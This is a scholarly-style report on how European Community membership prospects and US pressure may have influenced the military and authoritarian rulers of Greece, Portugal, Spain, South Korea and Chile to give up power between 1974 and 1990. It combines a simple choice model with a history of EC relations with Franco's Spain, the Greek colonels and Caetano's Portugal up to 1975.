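# European Community accession and US pressure as inducements for military rulers to leave power

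## The regimes, the outside powers and the terms used

Between 1974 and 1990, dictatorships in Greece, Portugal, Spain, South Korea and Chile gave way to elected governments. In each country, the military either governed or could block a change of regime. All five countries depended on richer democracies abroad. For the three in southern Europe, the main attraction was the European Economic Community, a trading bloc that admitted only democracies and later grew into the European Union. South Korea and Chile depended more on the United States, which pressed their rulers in 1987 and 1988 to let voters choose the next government.

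Scholars have never agreed on how much the outside powers mattered. Political scientists who compared these cases in the 1980s gave more weight to domestic causes. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez (2023), in *Transnational and International Dimensions of the Transitions*, describe how historians revised that view after about 2000, when the archives began to open, and they think the older thesis was wrong. Their evidence is good, but much of it concerns what foreigners did for the politicians who came after the dictators. Foreigners may have had hardly any influence on the military rulers' decision to leave, even if the historians are right about the rest.

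### Five different regimes

The term "military dictatorship" fits some of these governments much better than others. The dates of change in the table come from a list of democratisations since the early nineteenth century in Treisman (2020), *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"*. Treisman calls the dating approximate, but each of the five cases registers on all nine measures of democracy he lists.

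| Country | Who held power | How far the regime was military | How it ended | Dates of change (Treisman) | What the outside power offered or threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | A junta of colonels, after a coup in April 1967 | Fully: officers governed | Defeat over Cyprus in July 1974; officers called in a civilian, Konstantinos Karamanlis | 1974–5 | The Community froze its association agreement with Greece; accession followed in 1981 |
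| Portugal | António Salazar, then Marcelo Caetano, both civilians; from April 1974, officers | Civilian dictatorship first, government led by officers afterwards | Officers' coup on 25 April 1974; elected government in 1976 | 1974–6 | The Community gave the dictatorship a trade agreement, and in 1975 offered its successors aid tied to democratic standards; accession followed in 1986 |
| Spain | General Francisco Franco until November 1975, then King Juan Carlos | Mixed: a general at the head, with a single party, the Church and civilian ministers | Franco's death; reform from inside the regime; free election in June 1977 | 1975–8 | The Community gave a trade agreement but withheld membership, and suspended relations after executions in 1975; accession followed in 1986 |
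| South Korea | General Chun Doo Hwan, after a coup in 1979–80 | Military in origin, presidential in form | Mass protest; promise of a direct presidential election in June 1987; vote in December | 1987–8 | The United States supplied troops and a defence treaty, and warned against using force on the protesters |
| Chile | General Augusto Pinochet, after a coup in September 1973 | Military in origin, increasingly one man's presidency | Lost plebiscite in October 1988; civilian president in March 1990 | 1989–90 | The United States could oppose development loans and withdraw trade preferences |

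Greece is the straightforward case, since officers held the government and gave it up. Portugal is the case people most often misclassify. The Estado Novo ("New State") was a civilian dictatorship run by professors and lawyers and backed by a police force. In April 1974, officers who had lost hope of winning Portugal's colonial wars in Africa overthrew its prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, in a coup the Portuguese call the Carnation Revolution. Their Armed Forces Movement then dominated the provisional governments, with a general as president and, from July, a left-wing officer, Vasco Gonçalves, as prime minister. Caetano's fall therefore put soldiers into government and is not a case of military rulers yielding to Europe. The soldiers left government in 1976, though a council of officers kept constitutional powers until 1982.

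Spain is harder to classify. Franco had won a civil war at the head of an army, and the army remained the last guarantee of his rule, but civilians ran much of the state for most of his 36 years in power. No junta handed over power after his death. The king whom Franco had chosen appointed Adolfo Suárez, a civilian from inside the regime, to dismantle it, and it was unclear whether the generals would let him. ASKI (2026), the Greek archive of contemporary social history, still lists the nature of the Greek, Portuguese and Spanish regimes as an unresolved question in a volume that grew out of the fiftieth anniversaries of their fall.

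The three regimes also ended in different ways. Radcliff, Kornetis and Oliveira (2023), in *The Southern European Transitions to Democracy*, contrast Portugal's rupture with Spain's bargain between old elites and opposition, and note that Spanish politicians watched Lisbon mainly to learn what to avoid. Palacios Cerezales and Fernández Soriano (2023), in *Close, yet different*, observe that scholars have proposed, criticised and revived the idea of a common southern European model several times in four decades. All three countries became democracies, but even if they received the same outside offer, it may have influenced each transition differently and had little effect on some.

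Chun and Pinochet resemble each other more closely. Both were generals who seized power by force, took the title of president and wrote constitutions to suit themselves. Those constitutions also set deadlines. Chun had promised to serve a single term ending in early 1988, and Pinochet's constitution required a plebiscite on his rule by early 1989. In both countries, American pressure came shortly before a deadline the ruler had set himself, so it is hard to tell what the pressure added.

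### What the Community had to offer

Six countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) founded the Economic Community by treaty in 1957, alongside separate Communities for coal and steel and for atomic energy. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. A member could sell its industrial goods to the others free of tariffs, received common farm subsidies and regional funds, and had a vote in the council of ministers that made the rules. Its citizens could eventually work anywhere in the bloc. Outsiders could get only a trade agreement, which lowered some tariffs, or an association agreement, which added development money and the prospect of full membership. Greece signed an association agreement in 1961, while Spain in 1970 and Portugal in 1972 obtained only trade agreements.

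No article of the founding treaty said that members had to be democracies. The bar on dictatorships rested on political declarations and each existing member's power to veto a new one. According to Balios and Muñoz Sánchez, the Community first defined itself explicitly as a democratic project in reaction to the Greek colonels, but this had little practical effect on its policy towards dictatorships. Radcliff and colleagues report that in the hard economic times of the 1970s and early 1980s, people came to see membership as a key to stability for the three new democracies, though parts of the centre-left, most of all in Greece, distrusted the Community at first. They add that historians still argue over its effect at the decisive moments.

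### Why Seoul and Santiago depended on Washington

South Korea depended on the United States mainly for its defence. The Korean War had stopped in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and the South still faced a hostile army to the north. In May 1987 the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that about 40,000 American troops were in the country, and that American trade with South Korea exceeded trade with some of Washington's traditional European partners. The Cato Institute also notes the bilateral defence treaty and the tactical nuclear weapons that the United States kept in South Korea.

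But an American withdrawal would have weakened a front that Washington itself wanted to hold. President Jimmy Carter had already tried something similar. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, recounts that he came to office in 1977 determined to reduce the number of troops and troubled by the repression under Park Chung Hee, the general who ruled before Chun. Both issues badly strained the alliance. Park's own intelligence chief killed him in 1979, and another general took over. According to the Cato Institute's account of the 1987 protests, the Reagan administration "could only stand by helplessly". The account is part of an argument for ending the American commitment, so it is likely to play down what the commitment could achieve. Still, it is a good reason not to infer American influence from the number of soldiers alone.

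Washington's leverage over Pinochet was mainly economic. After a debt and banking crisis in 1982, his government relied on new loans from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and the United States held the largest single share of the votes in all three. Chilean exporters also sold heavily in the American market. Washington had little military help to withdraw, because Congress had banned arms sales to the regime in 1976. It also had no garrison in Chile, so it could not leave Pinochet exposed to an invader, as it could in principle have left Chun.

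### The terms

A *military exit* means that military rulers hand over government to civilians, whether or not officers keep some powers afterwards. The fall of a dictator does not by itself count as an exit. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, distinguish a leader's loss of power from the end of his regime, because someone from the same group may replace him and keep the regime going. This happened in Greece in November 1973, when the hard-line Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis displaced the junta's first leader and the officers stayed in power.

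By the same definition Chile counts as an exit, although Pinochet commanded the army until 1998. South Korea's exit is harder to date because Roh Tae Woo, who won the December 1987 election with about 37 per cent of the vote against a split opposition, was a retired general and Chun's chosen successor. A strict reader could put the exit in 1993, when a civilian became president. For studying outside pressure, 1987 is the better date because that was when the regime accepted a vote it could lose.

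An *inducement* is a reward or threat from outside that is meant to change a ruler's decisions. Foreign investment, tourism and migration transformed southern European societies in the 1960s, but they were not inducements in this sense because nobody offered them to Franco in return for stepping down.

The terms *leverage* and *linkage* come from Levitsky and Way's *International Linkage and Democratization* (2005), which defines leverage as a government's vulnerability to external pressure, and linkage as the density of a country's ties to the United States, the European Union and the institutions that Western states lead. This report uses leverage slightly more narrowly, to mean the penalty an outside actor can impose, or the benefit it can withhold, that the ruler cannot easily replace. A ruler who can turn to another country for support is harder to threaten. Franco's government, for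 example, delayed choosing between the German and French colour television systems for years so that Bonn and Paris would compete for its favour, partly by backing its approach to the Community. Linkage covers trade, travel, education, media and alliance ties, whether or not anybody uses them to bargain.

*External Influence and Democratization* (2014), a study of Russian and European influence in Ukraine and Belarus, makes the serious objection that these two terms leave out the domestic elites who can themselves tighten or loosen a country's ties. If that is right, dense ties with a democracy may partly result from what the rulers already wanted, and a correlation between ties and democracy would overstate what the outsiders achieved. The objection applies with some force to Spain, whose government sought closer relations with the Community from 1962. It applies less to South Korea, where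 a war and a hostile neighbour had left the rulers little choice of protector.

*Conditionality* means making a benefit depend on political behaviour that the giver states in advance. The Community's aid to Portugal in 1975 was conditional because it came with a requirement to respect democratic standards. When European governments withdrew their ambassadors from Madrid that autumn, they were instead punishing Franco's government for having executed five men. For most of the preceding decade, the Community's members had drawn closer to the Iberian dictatorships in the hope that prosperity and contact would weaken them. This approach, which Balios and Muñoz Sánchez call "change through rapprochement", relied on linkage and involved very little conditionality.

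### Starting, protecting and securing an exit

An inducement might *start* an exit by getting a ruler who meant to stay to agree to leave. It might *protect* an exit that has begun by stopping the ruler or the hard-liners around him from calling it off. Or it might *secure* an exit by keeping soldiers out of power once civilians govern. Arguments about outside pressure most often go wrong by treating evidence for one of these effects as evidence for another.

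South Korea's history before 1987 shows that an exit from authoritarian rule can start without being secured. Mass protest brought down a civilian strongman in 1960 and free elections followed, but nothing protected the new government, and Park led a coup a year later. Park's death in October 1979 created another opportunity. *If At First You Don't Succeed*, a study of the country's transition, describes how a provisional government committed itself to democratic elections and civil liberties, and how Chun violently seized control six months later. Nobody had protected this second exit, although many American troops were stationed in the country.

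Chile also went through a dangerous period, because Pinochet remained president and commander of the army for seventeen months after he lost the plebiscite. In Spain the danger came later in the transition. Civil Guards stormed parliament in February 1981, more than three and a half years after the first free election, while the country was negotiating its accession to the European Community.

Greece entered the Community six and a half years after the colonels had gone, and Spain and Portugal entered about a decade after their dictatorships ended. By then Franco was dead and the leading Greek colonels were in prison, so accession itself could only help to secure changes that others had started. Europe could have helped to start those changes only through the prospect of membership, and showing that it did would take evidence that this prospect influenced the rulers, or officers close to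 them, while they still held power. American pressure on Chun and Pinochet came while both men were in office, so it could have started or protected an exit. Showing that it did either would take evidence that the ruler was ready to do something else and changed his mind because of the consequences he expected from Washington.

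## How an outside reward or threat could change an armed ruler's choice

A military ruler who faces mass protest or an approaching deadline can give up office or try to hold on. Giving up office leaves him with his savings, his friends in the army, perhaps some say in politics, and his freedom if nobody puts him on trial. Holding on is a gamble, because soldiers may refuse to shoot and crowds may keep coming back. If he weighs the two courses coolly, he leaves when

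*E* > *pV* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *S*

Here *E* is what life after leaving power is worth to him, *p* is the chance that repression works, *V* is the value of power, *F* is what he loses if repression fails, and *S* is any penalty outsiders impose on him for using repression.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real dictator. The ruler values power at 100 and life after leaving it at 30, and counts failure as a loss of 50.

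| Chance that repression works | Outside penalty | Value of trying to stay | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 70 − 15 = 55 | 30 | Stays |
| 70% | 20 | 70 − 15 − 20 = 35 | 30 | Stays |
| 60%, because officers have doubts | none | 60 − 20 = 40 | 30 | Stays |
| 60%, because officers have doubts | 20 | 60 − 20 − 20 = 20 | 30 | Leaves |

In the case in the last row, neither the penalty nor the officers' doubts would be enough alone to make the ruler leave, but together they are. One historian could conclude that foreign pressure made him leave and another that the army did, and each would be right that he would have stayed without the cause they name. Some of the long argument over foreign and domestic causes may come from cases like this, where both were necessary.

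A penalty of 20 changes the ruler's choice only when he is already close to giving up. Without it, he leaves once the odds of successful repression fall below about 53 per cent, and the penalty raises that threshold to about 67 per cent. If the army is solid and the odds are 90 per cent, staying is worth 85, so outsiders would need a penalty of more than 55 to make him leave.

This arithmetic also assumes he is sure the penalty will come. If he thinks the chance is even, a penalty of 20 counts as 10, and the ruler in the last row has no preference either way. A penalty that will remain whatever he does has no effect on his choice. The existing American ban on arms sales to Chile was such a penalty, though Washington could have offered to lift it.

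A ruler discounts a reward to his whole country even more heavily. Suppose democracy would bring the country a benefit worth 100, such as entry to a rich trading bloc. The ruler gives the country's gain a tenth of the weight he gives his own, because he will be out of office when the benefit arrives and his opponents may take the credit. He also thinks it only half likely that the foreigners will deliver it. The offer therefore raises the value of leaving by 5, from 30 to 35. The ruler in the first row still prefers to stay by a wide margin, and doubling the prize would add only another 5. A believable promise that he will die at home and not in prison might do more, and would require almost nothing from the foreigners.

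### Where outsiders can push

Outsiders can change the ruler's own payoff, split his supporters, strengthen his opponents or make it safer for him to leave.

Loans that his government needs, visas for his family and foreign bank accounts all affect the ruler's own payoff. But an outsider who wants him to leave has to attach the penalty to staying. A threat to prosecute him abroad for past crimes may be just, but if he can escape trial only by staying in power, it penalizes leaving. If such a threat cuts the value of life after exit from 30 to 10, the ruler in the last row of the table, who was ready to go, now stays, because staying is worth 20 to him.

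Outsiders can also try to separate soft-liners from hard-liners. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) summarises the dominant account of how dictatorships end, in which soft-liners inside the regime strike deals with opposition moderates against the hard-liners. A foreign power can give the soft-liners an argument to use. An air force commander who needs American spare parts, or a finance minister who needs a loan next month, has more to lose from a bloody crackdown than the president's bodyguard does. A penalty too small to move the president may therefore move a general he relies on, and the president will then see repression as less likely to work.

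Until about 2000, theories of international institutions gave little guidance on how outside inducements work. Pevehouse (2002), in *Democracy from the Outside-In*, criticised them for offering no clear hypotheses about how such bodies influence politics inside a country. The book, which includes Greece among its cases, argues that regional organisations can change what particular groups, especially business elites and the military, stand to gain or lose from democracy. This approach is more promising than treating the country as a single actor responding to a single reward. But outsiders can only widen a split that already exists. Ooi (2011), in *Linkage & Leverage*, a conference paper on South Korea and Taiwan, judges that the difference between hard-liners and soft-liners was negligible in both regimes for much of the period before their democratic breakthroughs.

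Foreigners strengthen an opposition with money, publicity and election observers, and sometimes just by making protesters believe that the troops won't shoot. This last effect is central to Ooi's argument. She argues that outside scrutiny made repression more damaging to the rulers, and that fragmented opposition groups sensed this, united and pushed harder. She reaches this conclusion partly by elimination. During the 1970s both countries reached the income level at which many dictatorships fall, yet neither changed for about a decade, so she infers that something outside must have been decisive. That inference is weaker if other explanations remain, and in South Korea the deadline that Chun had set himself would also help to explain the timing. Foreign support can also backfire if the ruler uses it to persuade wavering officers that the protesters are working for another country.

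A ruler has more reason to leave if his safety is guaranteed. Treisman observes that many ousted autocrats end up in jail, so a ruler's fear of prison is realistic. Asylum, an amnesty, a pension or a command he keeps after the handover can all reduce that fear. A foreign enemy might even help, because officers could then expect a civilian government to still need an army.

### Promises that are hard to believe

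A guarantee of safety matters to a ruler only if he expects it to be kept after he can no longer enforce it. While the military is in power, civilian politicians have a strong reason to offer an amnesty. That reason is much weaker once the soldiers are back in barracks and the victims' families are asking for trials. The soldiers can foresee this, so the offer may not be enough to persuade them to leave power.

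The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, as Treisman summarises them, described a similar problem between rich and poor. A rich elite facing a revolt wants to end it by promising to share future income, but both sides know that the elite could stop paying once the crowds go home. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they can then enforce the promise themselves. When the military gives up power, the soldiers are the ones who fear being cheated, and general elections do not protect them because voters may want them put on trial.

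Officers can protect themselves by keeping some power, for example a veto over security policy or a commander whom the president cannot dismiss. This makes it easier for them to leave, but they can use the same powers to threaten the new government. A foreign state can protect a departing ruler with less risk to that government. It can offer him a house on its own soil, which no foreign prosecutor can enter without its permission. However, it cannot bind the courts of the country he left, and its own next government may not want to shelter him.

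The outside reward raises the same worry about whether the foreigners will keep their side of the deal. The ruler must leave first, and they deliver the reward later, possibly years later. By then he cannot easily take power back if they change their minds. The Community could not have solved this by granting the reward early, because a dictator who already had it would have lost his reason to go.

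Civilians who take over also have trouble making credible promises. Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations*, argue that leaders in a transition often gain by rolling back reforms to strengthen their own position, so others doubt their promises to keep them. Joining an international organisation helps make those promises credible. This theory explains how a military exit becomes secure, but it does not by itself give a general a reason to leave. Officers who feared a radical government might still have found leaving easier if they expected membership to restrain it.

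### The external incentives model

The most developed theory of membership as a reward comes from the European Union's later expansion to the east. In *Governance by Conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) reported comparative studies of how post-communist states adopted the Union's rules, and found that a bargaining account, the external incentives model, explained the pattern best. In this model, the Union sets conditions and offers a reward, which can range from aid to full membership. A government accepts if it expects to gain more from the reward than it will lose by complying. If it refuses, the Union usually withholds the reward without adding a punishment.

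Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, set out when such an offer should work. The terms have to be clear, since a government unsure exactly what it must do will delay or do the wrong thing. The reward has to be large and come reasonably soon. The government must also believe both the promise to give the reward and the threat to withhold it, and it will believe the threat less if another power offers something similar on easier terms. Finally, the difficulties of complying at home have to be bearable. These include resistance from "veto players", meaning institutions or groups strong enough to block the change, which can include an army.

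A promise of admission and a threat of exclusion are hard to make credible at the same time. If the Union gains little by admitting a country, it can easily threaten to keep the country out, but the country may doubt that it will ever get in. If the Union wants new members for its own security, it can promise admission convincingly but will find it harder to threaten exclusion. Minesashvili's *Europeanization in Times of War* describes how fast the Union granted candidate status to Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments had a similar problem during the Cold War with anti-communist dictators whom they wanted as allies.

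Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conclude that credibility matters most, and their examples are fairly persuasive. Turkey reformed after it became an official candidate in 1999 and slipped back as its hopes of joining faded. Macedonia's reforms slowed after Greece blocked its entry talks over the country's name. Croatia, by contrast, cooperated with the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the Union made the arrest of a wanted general a condition for starting negotiations. They acknowledge that Turkey's early reforms also had another cause, since the party that won power there wanted to weaken the old secular state for its own reasons.

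The evidence most relevant to military rulers is that the more a government relies on forbidden practices to stay in power, the less influence the Union has over it. Romania's government broke the rules to impeach an unpopular president who was unlikely to win another election anyway, and it generally gave way when Brussels objected. The governments of Hungary and Poland had more to lose and held out. A dictator has the most to lose, because he would have to give up office to meet the Community's main condition. *The External Incentives Model Embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2024), which tested the model on five of the Union's eastern neighbours, separates the costs of domestic transformation from regulatory costs. The distinction matters greatly for a general, because new food-safety rules would hardly affect him but a free election could ruin him.

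If the model is right, the prospect of membership should have influenced Franco and the Greek colonels very little, and the elected governments that followed them much more. Archival evidence that one of the dictators seriously prepared to give up power in exchange for entry would count against the model. So would evidence that officers in the new democracies plotted just as readily when accession was close and believable as when it was remote and doubtful.

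Compliance after entry is a harder test of this model. Once a country has joined, it has its reward and the Union has only weaker threats left, so compliance should get worse. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find that compliance with democratic standards did get worse in Hungary and Poland. But most of the new eastern members followed the single-market rules better than the older members did, which they admit is puzzling. If southern European soldiers stayed in barracks long after their countries had joined, the hope of admission cannot be the only reason.

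Schimmelfennig (2005) makes a stronger claim in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*. He argues that Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms would not have complied with them lastingly without the prospect of joining the European Union or NATO. He is right to limit this claim to the region, since South Korea and Chile remained democracies without any comparable organization to join.

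### Why ties might make threats work

Nobody could offer Chun or Pinochet accession to anything like the Community. Levitsky and Way's theory of leverage and linkage, in *International Linkage and Democratization*, fits their cases better. As Ooi summarises it, leverage depends on the target country's size and strength, whether it can turn to another patron, and whether the outside power has aims that compete with democracy. Levitsky and Way hold that leverage alone rarely persuades a regime to democratise, and that it works best alongside extensive linkage.

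They reason that ties to the West carry news of abuses to other countries, which makes a foreign response more likely. These ties also mean that some people inside the country, such as exporters, bankers or officers who trained in the West, would suffer from a quarrel with it. In the choice model, the ties make the ruler more certain that a penalty will follow a crackdown. They also make repression less likely to succeed, because more of the people he needs will hesitate to help.

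Ooi makes two criticisms, and both seem right. One is that competing aims make the outside power less willing to hurt a ruler, but do not make him any less vulnerable. Taiwan's government, for example, depended even more on American goodwill after the United States withdrew diplomatic recognition in 1979, yet Washington confined itself to what Ooi calls "quiet diplomacy". Washington did not want to weaken Taiwan further against China, and it no longer took much of the blame for what the island's government did at home.

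Ooi's other criticism is that linkage and leverage reinforce each other, so scoring them separately is misleading. Ties with South Korea gave Americans a stake in its politics, and in her account these Americans pressed their own government to take a stronger line. If so, a country's ties partly determine whether a foreign government uses the leverage it has over that country.

The theory would look weak if a ruler with dense Western ties and no other patron ignored a serious threat, or if pressure worked just as well where ties were thin. It also explains timing poorly, because South Korea depended heavily on Washington both in 1980, when Chun crushed his opponents, and in 1987, when he gave way. Ties build up slowly, so something that changed faster must explain the difference. Levitsky and Way also designed their framework for the years after the Cold War, and Ooi stretches it by applying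 it to 1987, when Washington still had strong reasons to tolerate an anti-communist general.

### Rulers who misjudge

All these theories assume that somebody in the regime weighs the alternatives and chooses. Treisman doubts that most democracies began this way. He examined 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and rated how well the evidence fitted several theories in which rulers give up or share power on purpose. Depending on the definition of democracy, at least one of those theories probably fitted 22 to 39 per cent of cases. Mistakes by the rulers probably contributed in 67 to 85 per cent.

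He argues that Pinochet overestimated his own popularity, called a vote, failed to manipulate it enough and lost. In Spain, he argues, members of the old regime trusted Juan Carlos and Suárez to preserve the system, but the two men dismantled it. If he is right, nobody in either regime, at least at the start, weighed leaving power against staying and chose to leave.

His percentages are uncertain because they depend on objective probabilities that are hard to recover a century later. He counts a choice as a mistake if another feasible course had a better expected result under those probabilities. He grants that it is hard to tell a ruler who blundered from one who was bound to lose. He also studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so he cannot say whether dictators who survived made fewer mistakes. None of the theories he tested concerns foreign rewards or threats, so his figures set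 no upper limit on their influence.

The choice model can account for some of this if *p* stands for the odds as the ruler sees them. A ruler who overestimates his chances will ignore a penalty that should have changed his decision. When he loses the vote, he has to choose again, and the same penalty may now be enough to stop him from cancelling the result. Outsiders could therefore protect an exit that began with the ruler's mistake. They may even contribute to his defeat if their observers make it harder to rig the count.

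Treisman's account would be wrong about Chile if documents showed that Pinochet expected to lose the plebiscite and held it anyway. It would be consistent with evidence that he expected to win, then prepared to annul the vote but backed down. Researchers would then need to determine whether US warnings or his fellow commanders' refusal to go along made him back down.

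## The European Community and the dictatorships before they fell, 1962 to 1975

If the external incentives model is right, a dictator should have turned down an offer of membership that required him to give up office. The Community's dealings with Greece, Spain and Portugal up to 1975 test that prediction only imperfectly, because for much of the period the Community had not clearly made such an offer. Member governments disagreed about whether a dictatorship could join, and Spain and Portugal obtained valuable trade agreements without making political reforms in return.

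### How the democratic condition arose

According to Fernández Soriano's *¿Asociación y democracia?* (2020), the drafters of the Treaty of Rome probably left democracy out on purpose. The plan for a European Defence Community, whose treaty mentioned human rights and contained the beginnings of a political union, had collapsed in 1954. When the governments signed the Treaty of Rome three years later, they kept to economics.

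Inside the Community, the demand that new members be democracies came mainly from the European Parliament, then a largely symbolic assembly. On 25 January 1962 it approved a report by Willi Birkelbach, a German Social Democrat whom the Nazis had imprisoned. Birkelbach wanted membership to require "the guaranteed existence of a democratic form of state" and acceptance of the principles of the Council of Europe, a separate and older organisation that promotes human rights. *The Long Road to Europe* (Powell, 2015) calls the report a very early expression of democratic conditionality. *Enlargement and the Historical Origins of the European Community's Democratic Identity, 1961–1978* (De Angelis and Karamouzi, 2016) points out that members of the Parliament were also looking for a role for their institution, and that a possible application from a dictatorship gave them one.

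Two weeks later, Spain's foreign minister, Fernando Castiella, asked for an association, modeled on the one Greece had just signed, that could eventually lead to full integration. Spanish officials knew about the Birkelbach report but went ahead anyway, with French and West German encouragement. Birkelbach then asked the Council of Ministers and the Commission, the Community's executive, whether they should even consider such a request. It was the first oral question a member of the Parliament had put to the Council, and neither body gave him a clear answer.

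The papers of both institutions show little enthusiasm for his cause. Jean Rey, the Belgian commissioner for external relations, thought the report rather academic. Robert Marjolin, a French Socialist, was the only commissioner who directly opposed the Spanish request. France and West Germany wanted a favourable reply, while the other four governments preferred not to commit themselves. On 6 March 1962 the ministers settled on a reply "as neutral as possible", which only acknowledged receipt.

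In June 1962 more than a hundred Spanish opposition figures met in Munich and called for democratic institutions in Spain before any association with the Community. Franco's government made those who went home choose between exile and confinement, and protests followed across Europe. The minutes that Fernández Soriano cites put the ministers' decision three months earlier, although Powell links the cool reply to the protests. The protests had a clearer effect in the Netherlands, where the lower house of parliament overruled the foreign minister and bound the government to make respect for the European Convention on Human Rights a condition of any accession.

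Spain asked again in February 1964. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, chaired the Council of Ministers that spring. At home, his fellow Socialists opposed any talks with Franco, while Solvay, a Belgian chemical company with plants in Spain, lobbied for an association. Spaak argued that association prepared a country for membership, which was impossible for Spain because it could not take part in Community institutions such as the European Parliament. He saw trade differently, since Belgium already traded with Spain. In June the ministers agreed to open talks without saying what kind of agreement would result. They also rejected an Italian proposal, supported only by Belgium, to refuse association to any country whose political system differed substantially from their own.

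Fernández Soriano argues that this led to an unwritten rule that a European state which might one day join had to be a democracy before it could become an associate. The European Union's later claim that democracy was always a condition of entry therefore oversimplifies the history. Socialist politicians, trade unions and the smaller member states had pushed for the rule, but the governments declined to write it down, and the treaties did not contain it until the 1990s.

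The rule excluding Franco's Spain from the Community was easy to doubt because it was unwritten, and French leaders gave him good reasons to think his exclusion would not last. In September 1972 the French president, Georges Pompidou, told a press conference that he wanted Spain in the Common Market as soon as possible, and a year later his foreign minister predicted that it would enter much sooner than people expected. In a 1973 passage quoted by Balios and Muñoz Sánchez, the Spanish writer José Luis López Aranguren asked why anyone should risk democratic concessions if the Community was going to let Spain in anyway.

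### What the Community froze in Greece

Greece already had an agreement with the Community to lose when the colonels seized power in April 1967. Its association treaty of July 1961 provided for a customs union, a part in the common farm policy, loans from the European Investment Bank and the prospect of membership. The coup is some evidence that the prospect of accession does not prevent military takeovers by itself.

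Members of the European Parliament wanted the Community to suspend its whole agreement with Greece. France and West Germany opposed even an open condemnation, because Greece belonged to NATO and the Soviet navy was expanding in the Mediterranean. Rey proposed as a compromise that the Community honour what it had already agreed with Greece but negotiate nothing new. The ministers accepted this in June without taking a formal decision.

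Talks on bringing Greek farming into the common policy, and on free movement for people and services, therefore never began. The loans stopped too. On 27 September 1967 the Commission voted eight to two, with four abstentions, against renewing the first financial protocol, although the bank's board wanted to keep lending. The protocol expired at the end of October. Greece had used only $69 million of the $125 million available under it, according to De Angelis and Karamouzi.

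Everything else went on much as before. The two sides kept cutting tariffs on schedule for a customs union in industrial goods, due in July 1968, and the association's joint bodies kept working. Outside the Community's institutions, France sold arms to the junta, and West Germany was the junta's second-largest arms supplier.

The colonels' reactions suggest that the refusal of loans hurt them more than the freeze on new talks. They did not object to the freeze at first, since the subjects it covered had never been under negotiation, but they protested vehemently when the Commission refused the loans. De Angelis and Karamouzi add that the freeze troubled the colonels as a blow to their legitimacy, and that they threatened the Commission with legal action to have it lifted. De Angelis and Karamouzi also note that most studies have found little concrete effect on the regime.

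The Council of Europe went further. In September 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece under the human rights convention. Of the four, only the Netherlands then belonged to the Community. The junta withdrew Greece from the Council on 12 December 1969, when a vote on expulsion was imminent. It had a fairly clear choice between changing its conduct and losing its seat, and it gave up the seat. But membership did not bring loans, tariff concessions or weapons. Fernández Soriano argues that European governments dealt with Greece in this forum because doing so did not endanger their military arrangements.

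### The trade agreements with Spain and Portugal

The negotiations with Spain lasted until 1970, partly because the negotiators could not agree what to call the result. Italy's representative suggested settling the terms first and the name later. They eventually chose "preferential agreement", a new legal category whose name suggested closer relations than a trade agreement but which promised less than an association. The Community reduced its industrial tariffs by an average of 63 per cent, and Spain reduced its own by 25 per cent.

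Guirao (2021), in *The European rescue of the Franco regime, 1950-1975*, makes the strongest case that the Community was lenient towards Franco, arguing that the member governments, acting together through the Community, helped to consolidate the dictatorship. On his account, Spain was much the weaker party in the talks of 1967 to 1970 but got nearly everything it asked for, including freedom from political conditions. Its negotiators persuaded the Six that economic growth would eventually make the regime more like its neighbours.

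The Community's agreement with Spain provided for a second stage leading towards a customs union, which depended on further negotiation. Moreno Juste (2015), in *The European Economic Community and the End of the Franco Regime*, says that the Community meant to complete that process only after Franco had gone. The agreement was therefore partly conditional, though the condition applied to benefits that Spain did not yet have.

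Portugal did at least as well. Marcelo Caetano's government asked for talks in 1970, nine years into Portugal's colonial wars, and trade unions and Socialist parties urged the Community to refuse. The Dutch government wanted to treat Portugal as the Community had treated Spain, and the Commission agreed. But in July 1972 Portugal signed a free-trade agreement similar to those the Community gave Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, all democracies. This was broadly what the Portuguese had wanted from the start. Fernández Soriano notes that their formal requests had never mentioned association or membership.

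The Community gave up considerable leverage over Spain. After 1970 Spain tried to extract better terms by hinting at more trade with eastern Europe and closer relations with the European Free Trade Association, the smaller bloc that Britain had led. Guirao finds that these attempts failed because Spanish farmers and manufacturers had no real alternative to the Community's market. Powell defends the Six's decision to keep that market open on the ground that shutting out Spanish goods would have punished the whole society. His defence is reasonable, but the Six still never tried the inducement most likely to hurt.

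### The executions of September 1975

In August 1975 the Spanish government brought back summary courts-martial and the death penalty for terrorism. Military courts then tried eleven people in connection with the murders of three policemen. A few days before the executions were due, the European Parliament demanded that the Community suspend all relations with Spain if they were carried out. This threat, unusually, was stated in advance and tied to a particular act. Franco's cabinet went ahead with five of the executions, which firing squads carried out on 27 September.

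European pressure may sometimes have saved lives. In December 1970, after protests across Europe and a warning from the Commission, Franco commuted the death sentences of six Basque militants. In 1975, after receiving letters from the British, French and West German leaders, his prime minister allowed the Socialist leader Felipe González a passport. A dictator could make these concessions without weakening his hold on office.

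After the executions, eight of the nine member states recalled their ambassadors. On 6 October the ministers declared that trade talks with Spain could not resume under the circumstances. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to cancel the 1970 agreement as well. France and Ireland feared that harsher criticism would provoke more violence and wanted to keep some influence in Madrid for the time after Franco, and the French position prevailed.

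According to Moreno Juste, the Socialist commissioners considered calling for the agreement to be cancelled, but the Commission quickly ruled this out because it would damage the trade of some member states. The commissioners preferred to suspend the talks, partly because this would not have grave repercussions for Spain. In terms of the choice model, they deliberately kept the outside penalty small.

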